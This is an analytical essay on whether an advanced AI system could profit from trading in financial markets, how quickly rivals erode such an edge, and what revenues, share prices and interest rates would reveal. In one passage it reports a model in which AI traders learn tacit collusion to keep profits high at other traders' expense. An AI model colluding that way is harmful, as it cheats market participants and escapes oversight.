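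The example sets the coefficient in front of the square root to 1, whereas Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842 across shares and 1.501 across traders. Those values would change the $46,000 to about $65,000 and $21,000 respectively, but doubling the edge would still multiply the profit by eight. The law describes how far the price moves between the first and last pieces of an order, so the average piece costs less than the example assumes. But the example also leaves out fees and the cost of closing the position later.

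The example is also less reliable for large orders. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the law holds when orders are a small enough share of volume and the trader is neither very fast nor very slow. For an edge of 2 per cent, the formula gives an order of 44 per cent of daily volume, which is too large to trust the result.

Spreading trades over many markets matters more than any of these corrections. A system with the same edge in 1,000 such markets would earn $46 million a day, or about $11.6 billion a year, and would account for only 2.8 per cent of the trading in each.

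That figure is optimistic. Only the most popular shares trade $1 billion a day, and a share that trades $10 million a day would yield about $460. Many of the 1,000 forecasts would also depend on the same view, such as one about interest rates, so they would often be wrong together. Buying one share can also raise the prices of related ones. *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game* (Keller and Tseng, 2026) extends Kyle's model to a continuum of assets and derives price impact across markets as well as within them. Even so, a system slightly better than people in hundreds of markets could earn more, and attract less attention, than one superb in a single market.

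### What competition leaves for the best-informed trader

Price impact would limit an AI system's trading profits even if nobody else ever found the same information. Competitors reduce those profits further, but they can't reduce everyone's trading profits to nothing. Grossman and Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that people could find out, traders who paid for information wouldn't earn the money back, so everyone would stop paying. Prices would then no longer reflect the information, and it would be worth paying for again. The market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover what they spend on information.

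In their model, traders decide whether to pay a cost c to learn about an asset. Each new informed trader lowers the gains of the others, because prices reveal more to those who have not paid and fewer uninformed people are left to trade with. Traders keep switching until both choices are equally attractive, at which point:

variance facing uninformed traders / variance facing informed traders = e^(2ac)

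The variance measures how uncertain a trader still is about what the asset will pay, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.05, uninformed traders face about 10.5 per cent more variance than informed ones. If AI halves the cost of the information, the gap falls to about 5.1 per cent. Cheaper analysis makes prices more accurate and gives the people who do it less of an advantage.

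This applies when anyone can buy the same information at the same cost. A developer with a system that nobody else can match is more like Kyle's lone insider. The paradox also weakens the argument that markets are too efficient for any AI system to beat, because somebody has to earn money by correcting prices, and an AI system could do that.

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI traders would earn more than people. In the model, people receive private signals about what an asset is worth, while AI traders see only prices and learn by trial and error with profit as the reward (reinforcement learning). The most sophisticated people there always earn more than the AI, because they can also learn from prices and they trade cautiously to reveal less of their information.

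The AI can beat naive people, who ignore what prices reveal, but only under narrow conditions. There must be little noise trading, or prices are too erratic to learn from. People's private signals must also be of middling quality, because very good signals are worth more than anything the AI can infer from prices, and very poor ones put too little information into prices for the AI to find. As more AI traders join, they converge on the same strategy and each one's profit falls towards zero.

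The AI in the model has no private information, a choice made to isolate the value of learning from prices. Real systems can also read company reports, follow the news and buy data. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt AI that learns only from past prices, but it is little evidence about a system that has information its rivals lack.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines AI that is better at analysing public records. When the owner of such a system trades on its analysis, the price comes to reflect part of that analysis, and investors with weaker models can benefit without doing the work. Upgrading to the stronger model is then worth only what it reveals beyond the price and the investor's other information. In simulated markets with trained neural networks, the gain from upgrading fell by 44 per cent as the stronger model spread, so more than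 half of it remained. This estimate comes from only three training runs.

Shimao also tested the idea on real company earnings. Adding current market information, such as the share price, reduced a simple model's forecast error by 0.60 per cent and a more advanced model's by 0.14 per cent. The simple model's larger improvement suggests that a developer could lose part of its advantage through spillover, which is knowledge that reaches rivals without the developer selling it to them. But both improvements were small, so rivals probably could not recover much of the developer's analysis from prices alone.

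More competitors do not always mean lower profits. In a model from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023), AI traders with private information learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. If real systems did the same, several developers could reach similar abilities and all keep earning unusually high profits at other traders' expense.

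### How fast rivals use up an edge

Alpha decay is the decline of a strategy's alpha as others find and use it. It is easiest to measure when a strategy's discoverers publish it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26 per cent less outside the periods the original studies covered, and 58 per cent less after publication. Flukes in the original data could explain at most the 26 per cent, so McLean and Pontiff attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors learning of the strategies and trading on them.

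Much of the edge survived, but a trader's profit can fall much faster than the edge. In the worked example, profit is proportional to the cube of the edge. If the edge falls to 42 per cent of its original level, the most profitable order falls to 18 per cent of its original size and the profit to about 7 per cent. A decline that looks moderate in a study of returns can therefore eliminate nearly all of a large trader's profit.

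*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the website of the hedge fund firm CFM, suggests that this erosion has worsened. The drop in a new strategy's risk-adjusted performance grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Faster copying by investors could explain the trend, but so could researchers publishing more flukes.

When many firms already know about an opportunity, they compete on speed. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described such a race in a 2015 article on high-frequency trading. A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. When the price of one moves, a trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up. Competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. In a race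 like this, even a tiny lead can win a firm most of the profit if rivals never close it.

Advantages in interpreting news last longer than that. The LLM forecasts in the headline study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang covered the next day or two. Their value fell as LLMs spread, unsurprisingly, since anyone can buy access to a similar model. A developer that kept a better model to itself would not face such imitation until a rival trained one as good.

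### What happened to hedge funds that used AI

In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) measured how much the early advantage of hedge funds using AI had shrunk. They identified these funds by their strategy descriptions, in a sample of 7,896 US hedge funds with data from 2005 to 2024.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that before 2017, hedge funds that used AI earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds, or about 6 points a year. In later years the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The monthly advantage shrank by about 0.06 points a year; at that rate, it would disappear in about eight years. Funds that had adopted AI early lost their advantage too.

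The early advantage probably came from AI. Over the whole period, AI funds earned about 0.35 points a month more than non-AI funds run by the same firms, so the difference did not arise only because better-run firms chose to use AI. But these results are averages across a group of funds, and one excellent fund could have kept its lead while the average fell.

Why the advantage disappeared is less clear. AI funds don't appear to have all been making the same trades, because their returns barely moved together. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds. The 2025 draft of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* had reported that AI funds moved together more than others, so this result may depend on how the researchers classify funds. AI funds also held only about $12 billion in 2024, little more than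 1 per cent of US hedge fund assets, so they seem unlikely to have competed away their own profits. Other firms may have adopted similar methods without advertising them, but the data don't establish this.

*Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2025) found a more lasting benefit among mutual funds, where combining machine learning with human expertise contributed to good performance over long periods and in different market conditions. The contrast with hedge funds suggests that how a firm uses AI may affect how long its advantage lasts.

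Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that a trading signal now loses half its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI. Their formula is:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which a signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra fading caused by AI traders acting on similar signals. With θ at 1.2 per cent a month and no AI traders, a signal's half-life is about 58 months. Cutting that to 18 months would require a δ of about 2.7 per cent a month, so AI trading would have to erode signals about twice as fast as everything else combined.

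The 18 months is a model result that assumes 70 per cent of institutions use AI to make forecasts and that their signals have a correlation of 0.6. The researchers compare the model with simulated fund returns, but they calibrated those returns to the same shortening of half-lives, so the comparison cannot confirm that shortening. The very low correlation between real AI funds also makes the assumed signal correlation less plausible, although funds can receive similar signals and still trade differently.

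If the estimate were right, large traders' profits would shrink even faster than their edge. Profit in the worked example depends on the cube of the edge, so it halves three times as fast. If the edge had an 18-month half-life, the profit from the best trade would halve every six months, and if the half-life were five to seven years, it would halve every 20 to 28 months. On either estimate, an owner that relied on a single strategy would lose most of its profit within a few years.

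### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has earned exceptional returns for far longer than these estimates suggest. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, it earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and about 39 per cent after fees. Luck can't plausibly explain such high returns over three decades, even for the best of thousands of funds.

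Renaissance kept its methods secret and limited the size of its Medallion fund. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money, so the fund mostly served the firm's own staff. It also paid out profits to keep the fund at roughly $10 billion. At 66 per cent a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years if the owners reinvested everything. They withdrew profits instead, which is good evidence that Medallion's strategies could not absorb much more money. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which trade more slowly, have had much more ordinary returns.

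Medallion's success is compatible with alpha decay because its researchers combined many small edges and kept looking for new ones as the old ones faded. An AI system that could find new strategies faster than rivals used up the old ones could also stay ahead, even if each strategy lasted only months.

Other firms knew for decades that Renaissance was earning more than they were, but they could not reproduce its results because they lacked its data, its software and the people who had built them. Competitors of a frontier AI developer might have an easier task because they already train similar general models. A rival's next model could find many of the same trading opportunities even if the developer's secrets never leaked.

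## Whether a developer would hide a profitable system or sell it

A developer that expects rivals to catch up has limited time to profit from a better system. It can use the system itself or sell access. In 2024 Ethan Mollick suggested that traders would be the first to know about a superhuman AI system, because their strategies would stop working. In March 2026 he argued that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast with such a system, so the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". According to gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he added that this would be better than charging customers to connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

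The two claims are hard to reconcile. If the system took enough profit to break other traders' strategies, those traders would know that something had changed. If the owner traded little enough to go unnoticed, the other traders' strategies would keep working, and those traders would not be the first to know. Both claims can hold only if traders see their profits fall without learning why, or if the owner starts quietly and later trades so heavily that others notice.

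The argument for secrecy also assumes that trading is the most profitable use of the system, that hiding the system earns more than selling access to it, and that the owner can keep the secret and is free to do so.

### What other traders would notice

How soon a trader would notice a new competitor depends on how steady the trader's profits were before. Suppose a competitor halves a strategy's average profit without changing its volatility. If the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of S, the fall equals S/2 times the yearly volatility, and after T years its t-statistic is:

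t ≈ (S / 2) × √T

Reaching t = 2 takes (4/S)² years, where S is the fund's Sharpe ratio. That is 64 years for a ratio of 0.5, four years for 2, three months for 8 and about three weeks for 16. Very fast traders with steady daily profits could therefore detect a loss within weeks, while most fund managers would put the same loss down to bad luck.

A trader who notices the fall still has to work out what caused it, and strategies have failed together before for ordinary reasons. In Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, the finance writer Byrne Hobart recalls the "Quant Quake" of 2007. Many funds had borrowed to spread their money across the same strategies, so when one fund had to sell, the others lost money and had to sell too. In a milder episode in the summer of 2025, funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4 per cent in under two months while broad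 markets rose 8 per cent. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites this as an example of too many funds holding similar positions, and warns that funds built on the same two or three AI models will do the same.

So the symptom that Mollick described in 2024 could appear with ordinary AI models, or without any AI. Traders might well be the first to see signs of a superhuman system, but they would have to rule out many likelier explanations before they had good reason to believe one existed.

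### Whether trading is the best use of such a system

Hobart gives two reasons to doubt that trading would be the best use of such a system. One is that prices are unusually hard to learn from, because traders hide what they know and erase the patterns they find by trading on them. Suppose a large, clumsy sale would push a share's price down by 1 per cent over a day. A trader who recognises such sales starts buying when the price is down 0.5 per cent, which stops the fall. Anyone who later studies the price record sees only a slight dip on heavy trading. To detect the original pattern, a new system would have to infer how prices would have moved if a thousand other traders had not already acted.

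Mollick could reply that a superhuman system could do this, since he thinks its advantage in markets follows "almost by definition". Hobart's other objection is that even a system better than people at everything might earn more from something other than trading. He points out that the largest fortunes come mostly from owning software companies, especially those that sell advertising. A system that could predict how a fund manager would react to a rival's decision could probably also persuade that manager, and well-paid people who never trade, to buy a faster car.

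Hobart's argument is stronger on how much a system could earn in total than on how soon it could start earning, and Mollick was writing about making money fast. Software company owners took years to build products and win customers, whereas a trading system needs only capital and market access. The gap in earnings is also smaller than the rich lists suggest. Medallion's average return of 66 per cent on roughly $10 billion comes to $6.6 billion a year before fees. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was about twice that, but the company spent more than it took in. A developer that matched Medallion that year would have made more profit from trading than OpenAI made from its customers.

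### Earning less to stay hidden

Hobart also suggests that a trader can accept less profit to make copying less likely. In his example, a trader can use a signal fully and make $1 million a year, with a 50 per cent chance each year that someone copies it, or trade less and make $500,000 a year, with a 20 per cent chance. If copying ends the profit from the following year, the expected total is the yearly profit divided by the yearly chance of copying, which is $2 million for trading fully and $2.5 million for trading less.

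The advantage is fragile, because restraint earns more only by earning for longer. If the trader values money received a year later at 10 per cent less than money received now (strictly, divides it by 1.1), both choices are worth about $1.83 million. The same thing happens if a rival might develop an equally good system without copying anything. If the chance of copying is q and the chance of an independent rival is h, then:

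expected total = yearly profit / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − h))

| Yearly chance of an independent rival | Trading fully | Trading less |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 million | $2.50 million |
| 9% | $1.83 million | $1.83 million |
| 25% | $1.60 million | $1.25 million |
| 50% | $1.33 million | $0.83 million |

If the chance is above about 9 per cent, the trader should take the larger profit and accept the greater risk of exposure. A frontier developer with several close rivals almost certainly faces a higher chance than that. On Hobart's figures, such a developer would have little reason to take the smaller profit, which makes Mollick's 2024 claim more plausible and his 2026 claim less so.

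### Who would notice in *Life 3.0*

In the text from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* that Thompson reprinted, the secret team also limits its earnings from online piecework to about $1 million a day, partly because earning more would draw attention.

At this stage few people have much to notice. The rest of the company sees the team as dreamers decades from their goal, and the team never has to ask the chief financial officer for money because it has income from piecework. The workers who used to do these tasks would be the most likely to sense a change, since they would find fewer tasks available. But they could not tell one AI system with thousands of false accounts from thousands of new competitors.

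Trading would have exposed the team mainly to the firms it traded with, but the team chooses to sell its own products because it expects to earn more that way. Although Tegmark's owners want secrecy as much as Mollick's do, they disagree with Mollick about the best use of the system and end up in a far more visible business.

The media company needs much more concealment than the piecework did. The team starts with animation so nobody asks who the actors are, and it holds back films with lifelike simulated actors even after the system can make them. It claims to buy its programmes from small producers in places like Yakutsk, where it expects few journalists to visit. It also hires real screenwriters as a distraction and builds its own data centres through shell companies, because heavy use of rented computing would look suspicious.

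Rival studios would notice the lost viewers, and local staff might wonder why they never met a production team. Builders and electricity suppliers would know the size of the data centres. Nobody in the story connects these facts, but each new business means more people know one of them. A real owner would also have to file tax returns, pass bank checks and sign contracts without alerting people whose job is to look for inconsistencies.

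### DeepMind's trading project

DeepMind tried to build a trading system. It began talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in 2015, the year after Google bought the laboratory. That December, a BlackRock team met DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and other executives in London. According to notes from the meeting, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said it would first "solve" intelligence and then everything else. One person familiar with the meeting said that, after this, talk of markets sounded "grubby". The companies kept talking and envisaged a joint project called DeepTick.

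DeepMind later decided to do the work alone. The effort lasted years and involved more than 20 researchers and engineers. Their AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but that is weak evidence that it would have made money. Former employees said the complexity of markets had proved challenging even for AI.

No press report described the project until November 2025, about ten years after the London meeting. So a large developer can keep a trading project out of the news for a long time, even when outsiders know about the early talks. But DeepMind had no known trading profits to notice, which made this secret much easier to keep than the one Mollick had in mind. The work was also partly public, since the project's manager wrote on his LinkedIn profile that he had worked on a product for investment management.

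Accounts differ on how the project ended. People familiar with it said that it "fizzled out" and that Hassabis was focused on other things. Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, that Google stopped it. Both could be true, because Google could easily have stopped a project that Hassabis was not defending.

If Google stopped the project, DeepMind could not have chosen to keep trading, however profitable it might have become. If Hassabis lost interest, he had better uses for his researchers. He also had little need for the money, because Google was funding DeepMind. British filings show that DeepMind has spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. A project already making large real profits might have been harder to abandon.

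### How Jane Street's strategy became public

Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, had large profits to hide. In 2023 it made about $1 billion from a strategy for trading options in India. An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an index. Two of the firm's traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, joined the hedge fund Millennium in February 2024. Jane Street sued them and Millennium on 12 April, accusing them of stealing the strategy.

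Jane Street went to court to protect its secret strategy, and blacked out most of its description of the strategy in the public version of its complaint. But at a hearing in the case a week later, lawyers accidentally ended that secrecy by revealing both the country and the $1 billion profit, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

Jane Street inferred from its own results that someone was copying it. The firm said that its profit from the strategy fell by more than 50 per cent almost immediately after the traders left, and that a new entity had started placing orders that mirrored its own (Business Today, 2024). Mollick's 2024 claim relies on this kind of evidence, which a firm with very steady profits could gather within weeks.

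The inference may still have been wrong. Schadewald said that he and Spottiswood had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, so they could not have cost Jane Street the more than $150 million it claimed for February and March (Bloomberg, *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets*, 2024). Lawyers for the defendants later said that Jane Street's India options team had posted record results in the months after the two men left (Bloomberg Law, *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium*, 2024). The two sides settled in December 2024, so no court decided who was right. They did not disclose the terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

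By then the lawsuit had caught the attention of India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). According to *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), reproduced by the National Stock Exchange of India, press reports about the lawsuit prompted a preliminary examination in April 2024. SEBI asked the exchange to study the firm's trades that July, set up a larger team in December, and barred four Jane Street companies from the market on 3 July 2025.

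SEBI alleged that Jane Street had manipulated the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. On days when options on the index expire, trading in the options is far larger than trading in the shares. On 17 January 2024 it was 353 times as large, measured by the exposure the options gave. A firm with enough capital could therefore move the index by trading the shares and profit from the options. SEBI accused Jane Street of buying the shares and related futures to hold the index up while it built options positions that would gain when the index fell. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that this allegedly happened on 18 days.

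The firm made $4.3 billion from trading in India between January 2023 and March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that SEBI would seize about $570 million of this as unlawful gains. That is about 13 per cent, so SEBI did not treat most of the profit as illegal. SEBI also stated that profits alone are not a sign of wrongdoing, though it used them to choose which days to examine.

SEBI could have calculated those profits much earlier. The exchange had recorded every trade, and SEBI first identified the firm's accounts by the janestreet.com domain given when they were opened. The data were available from early 2023, but SEBI's chronology starts with the press reports of April 2024. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, Jane Street's lawyer attributed the later investigation to a complaint from another trading firm, a hedge fund based in the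 United Arab Emirates. The lawyer said that SEBI set up its new team after this complaint, even though two reviews in 2024 had reportedly found no evidence of manipulation.

SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the disputed money. The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more documents, including detailed records of the orders. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal put off its ruling, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating, so there is no final finding on whether Jane Street manipulated the index. SEBI has also said that its final order could be much broader than the first, according to Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*.

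The case suggests that a firm can earn billions before the public knows what it is doing, but that secrecy depends heavily on its staff. An AI developer might be less exposed to copying, because a departing employee could not easily rebuild a system that had cost billions to train. The employee could still tell a new employer that the system existed and made money, and a lawsuit to prevent this could reveal as much as Jane Street's did. Jane Street stayed profitable after the publicity, so Mollick's owner might also keep earning after the secret was out, though with regulators watching. SEBI ordered Indian exchanges to monitor Jane Street's positions closely until its case against the firm ends.

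### Why developers sell access

OpenAI's early plan partly resembled the one Mollick describes. According to AI Now Institute (2024), the company had no business model before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and its leaders expected AGI itself to bring the profits. But a developer that waits for such a system has to pay for computing in the meantime. Without its reported $13 billion of revenue in 2025, OpenAI would have had to raise up to $21 billion to spend the same amount, although some of that spending went on serving customers.

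Investors who supply such sums want evidence that they will get their money back, and sales are evidence they can check. Secret trading profits help a developer raise money only if it discloses them, and every investor it tells could leak the news. A developer preparing to list its shares has even more reason to protect its sales. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) makes this point and warns that withholding the latest models would probably demolish a developer's API revenue.

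According to the same analysis, the best choice depends on how close the rivals are. One or two developers with a long lead should sell their models at a high mark-up, while several developers with equally good models should sell products built on them. A developer with a narrow lead might do best to stop selling its strongest model and use it to build products that rivals cannot match. On this view, a long lead is a reason to sell, whereas Mollick thinks it is a reason for secrecy. The analysis doesn't consider trading, and including it changes its conclusion.

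Suppose a system could make $10 billion a year by trading in secret until a rival matched it. If the developer sold access instead, it would make $6 billion a year during its lead, then a total of $4 billion from customers who stayed. With a six-month lead, trading would make $5 billion and selling $7 billion. With a one-year lead, both would make $10 billion. With a three-year lead, trading would make $30 billion and selling $22 billion. These amounts are invented, but selling becomes more attractive as rivals get closer, because customers can stay after the lead ends. Big Technology predicts five, six or seven developers at the frontier, which would make long leads harder to keep.

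Developers' statements about their intentions are less informative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea of hoarding the best models in July 2026, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." A developer that planned to keep a system secret would also have reason to say this. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. According to people familiar with the offer, OpenAI wanted to ensure that neither company cut corners on safety. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred to continue alone, so the companies never tested whether they would keep such a promise once one of them had something valuable to hide.

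A developer could also do both, selling one model to the public while trading with a better, unreleased one. Trading might need only a small part of its computing, and sales would pay for training the next model. Sales would also give the developer an ordinary explanation for its growing wealth, which the team in Tegmark's story had to invent.

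## What revenues, asset prices and official statistics would show the public

A developer that sells access to its system shows the public signs of its success, unlike one that trades in secret. These signs would appear first in the developer's revenue, then in share and bond prices, and last in official statistics. All three can change a lot when no AI system out-earns people, and can fail to show it when one does.

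### Run rates, leaks and filings

Developers usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in far less over the past year.

Most of the run rates published for Anthropic come from the company itself. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists those announced with its funding rounds in February and May 2026, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* lists those it disclosed before listing its shares. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's finance chief stated the company's run rates for 2024 and 2025, but the later figures come from press reports. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave investors a figure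 of about $50 billion in September. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources for the same figure at the end of November.

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion (company) | about $1 billion (company) |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (Futurum Group) |
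| February 2026 | – | $14 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion (company) |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | $71 billion (company) |
| October 2026 | – | $81 billion (company) |
| November 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | – |

Leaked figures vary in quality. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with the matter who put revenue for all of July to September at $10 billion. A run rate of $70 billion implies nearly $6 billion a month, so September alone would have had to bring in more than half of the quarter's revenue, which is hard to believe. The $70 billion figure also conflicts with the $50 billion that OpenAI reportedly gave investors.

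A leak about Anthropic was much more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent. The official figures, published days later, were about $17 billion and 15 per cent.

Those official figures came from an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, but the public could not read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) until 26 October. It listed booked revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*. The public therefore waited until almost ten months after the end of 2025 for that year's figure,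 which was about half the year-end run rate. Both numbers can be right, because a fast-growing company earns most of its yearly revenue in the last few months.

The delay is now shorter. Anthropic published its July–September results on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). As a listed company, it has to keep publishing quarterly accounts. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders will depend for longer on its announcements and on leaks.

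The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) gives 48 per cent as the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces, which would be about $8 billion of the third quarter's $17 billion. The cloud companies would have to keep about 85 per cent of that money for accounting alone to explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's $10 billion. They almost certainly keep much less, so Anthropic probably did sell more.

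### What a developer's sales leave out

If a developer's revenue started at $1 billion and grew tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion after two years. The developer would then be one of the largest software businesses in the world, but its revenue would be equal to only about 0.3 per cent of US output. After a third year, its revenue would be $1 trillion, or about 3 per cent. Its sales could therefore go from barely noticeable in national statistics to obvious within about a year. The first part of this path is realistic, since Anthropic's booked revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025.

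Even sales on that scale would show demand for the system without showing that it out-earns people. A firm that pays $1,000 to use a model adds the same amount to the developer's revenue whether it gains nothing or makes $10,000 with it. Usage-based charges made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Grandhi, so an agent that takes twice as many steps to finish the same task can bring in more money.

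Some customers may be buying access to the model to train their own models rather than for the work it does. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and suggests that they probably included rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers.

Revenue can also understate how useful a system has become. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. When competition forces prices down, more of the benefit goes to customers instead of appearing in the developer's accounts.

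Revenue is mainly useful for comparing one model with another. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing after its new model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. So if a developer sold a model that was clearly better than its rivals, the developer's sales would probably rise within a quarter or two.

Profits need to be interpreted as carefully as sales. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, according to Financial Express. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Its operating loss was only $693 million. OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's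 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Public accounts make large profits harder to hide. A listed developer that earned $5 billion from trading would have to include the money in its audited results, and analysts would ask where it came from. A few million dollars could go unnoticed under "other income", as could a much larger sum if the developer belonged to a company as big as Google's parent, Alphabet.

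### Share prices

Share prices respond to news within minutes, but a developer's share price is a forecast of the company's profits, so it can move sharply even when the technology has not changed. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026, after the company disclosed some financial details.

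The first day of public trading was just as unsettled. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company sold shares at $83 and that trading opened at $111.50. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so the market's estimate of Anthropic's value fell by 13 per cent in a few hours.

Other companies' share prices might be a better guide. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected AGI, they would pay more for AI companies and for whatever AI needs, such as chips, and less for companies that AI could replace. A fall in the shares of firms whose main asset is a skilled workforce would fit that pattern. But a recession, higher interest rates or a new competitor could also cause such a fall, and investors would argue about the cause for months.

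### The interest-rate argument

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024). Real interest rates are rates after inflation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or kill them.
2. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, because they will need the money less later. People who expect to die have less reason to save too.
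3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long-term bond, they would demand the higher rate today.

Long-term real interest rates were low when the three economists first made the argument in 2023, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. They preferred interest rates to share prices as a test because transformative AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth would increase future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today.

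The standard formula behind the second and third premises is:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × g

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the real rate is 3 per cent. If AI instead raises growth to 10 per cent after five years, average growth over ten years is 6 per cent, and investors who are sure of this would demand 7 per cent on a ten-year bond.

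Investors are rarely sure, and the signal is much weaker when they have doubts. If they give this scenario a 10 per cent chance, the formula's rate rises only from 3 to about 3.3 per cent, and government borrowing, inflation risk or a change in central bank policy could cause a rise that small. A 50 per cent chance raises the rate to 4.8 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies within the ten years adds about one percentage point, more than the same chance of this scenario. Interest rates would give an unmistakable signal only after most investors had already come to expect this scenario.

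One objection is that too few traders know or care about AI to move prices. The market for US government debt is so large that a handful of convinced investors could bet everything they have without moving it much. A believer in efficient markets would answer that a profitable trade attracts other investors' money, but that happens only if those investors can see that the trade is profitable.

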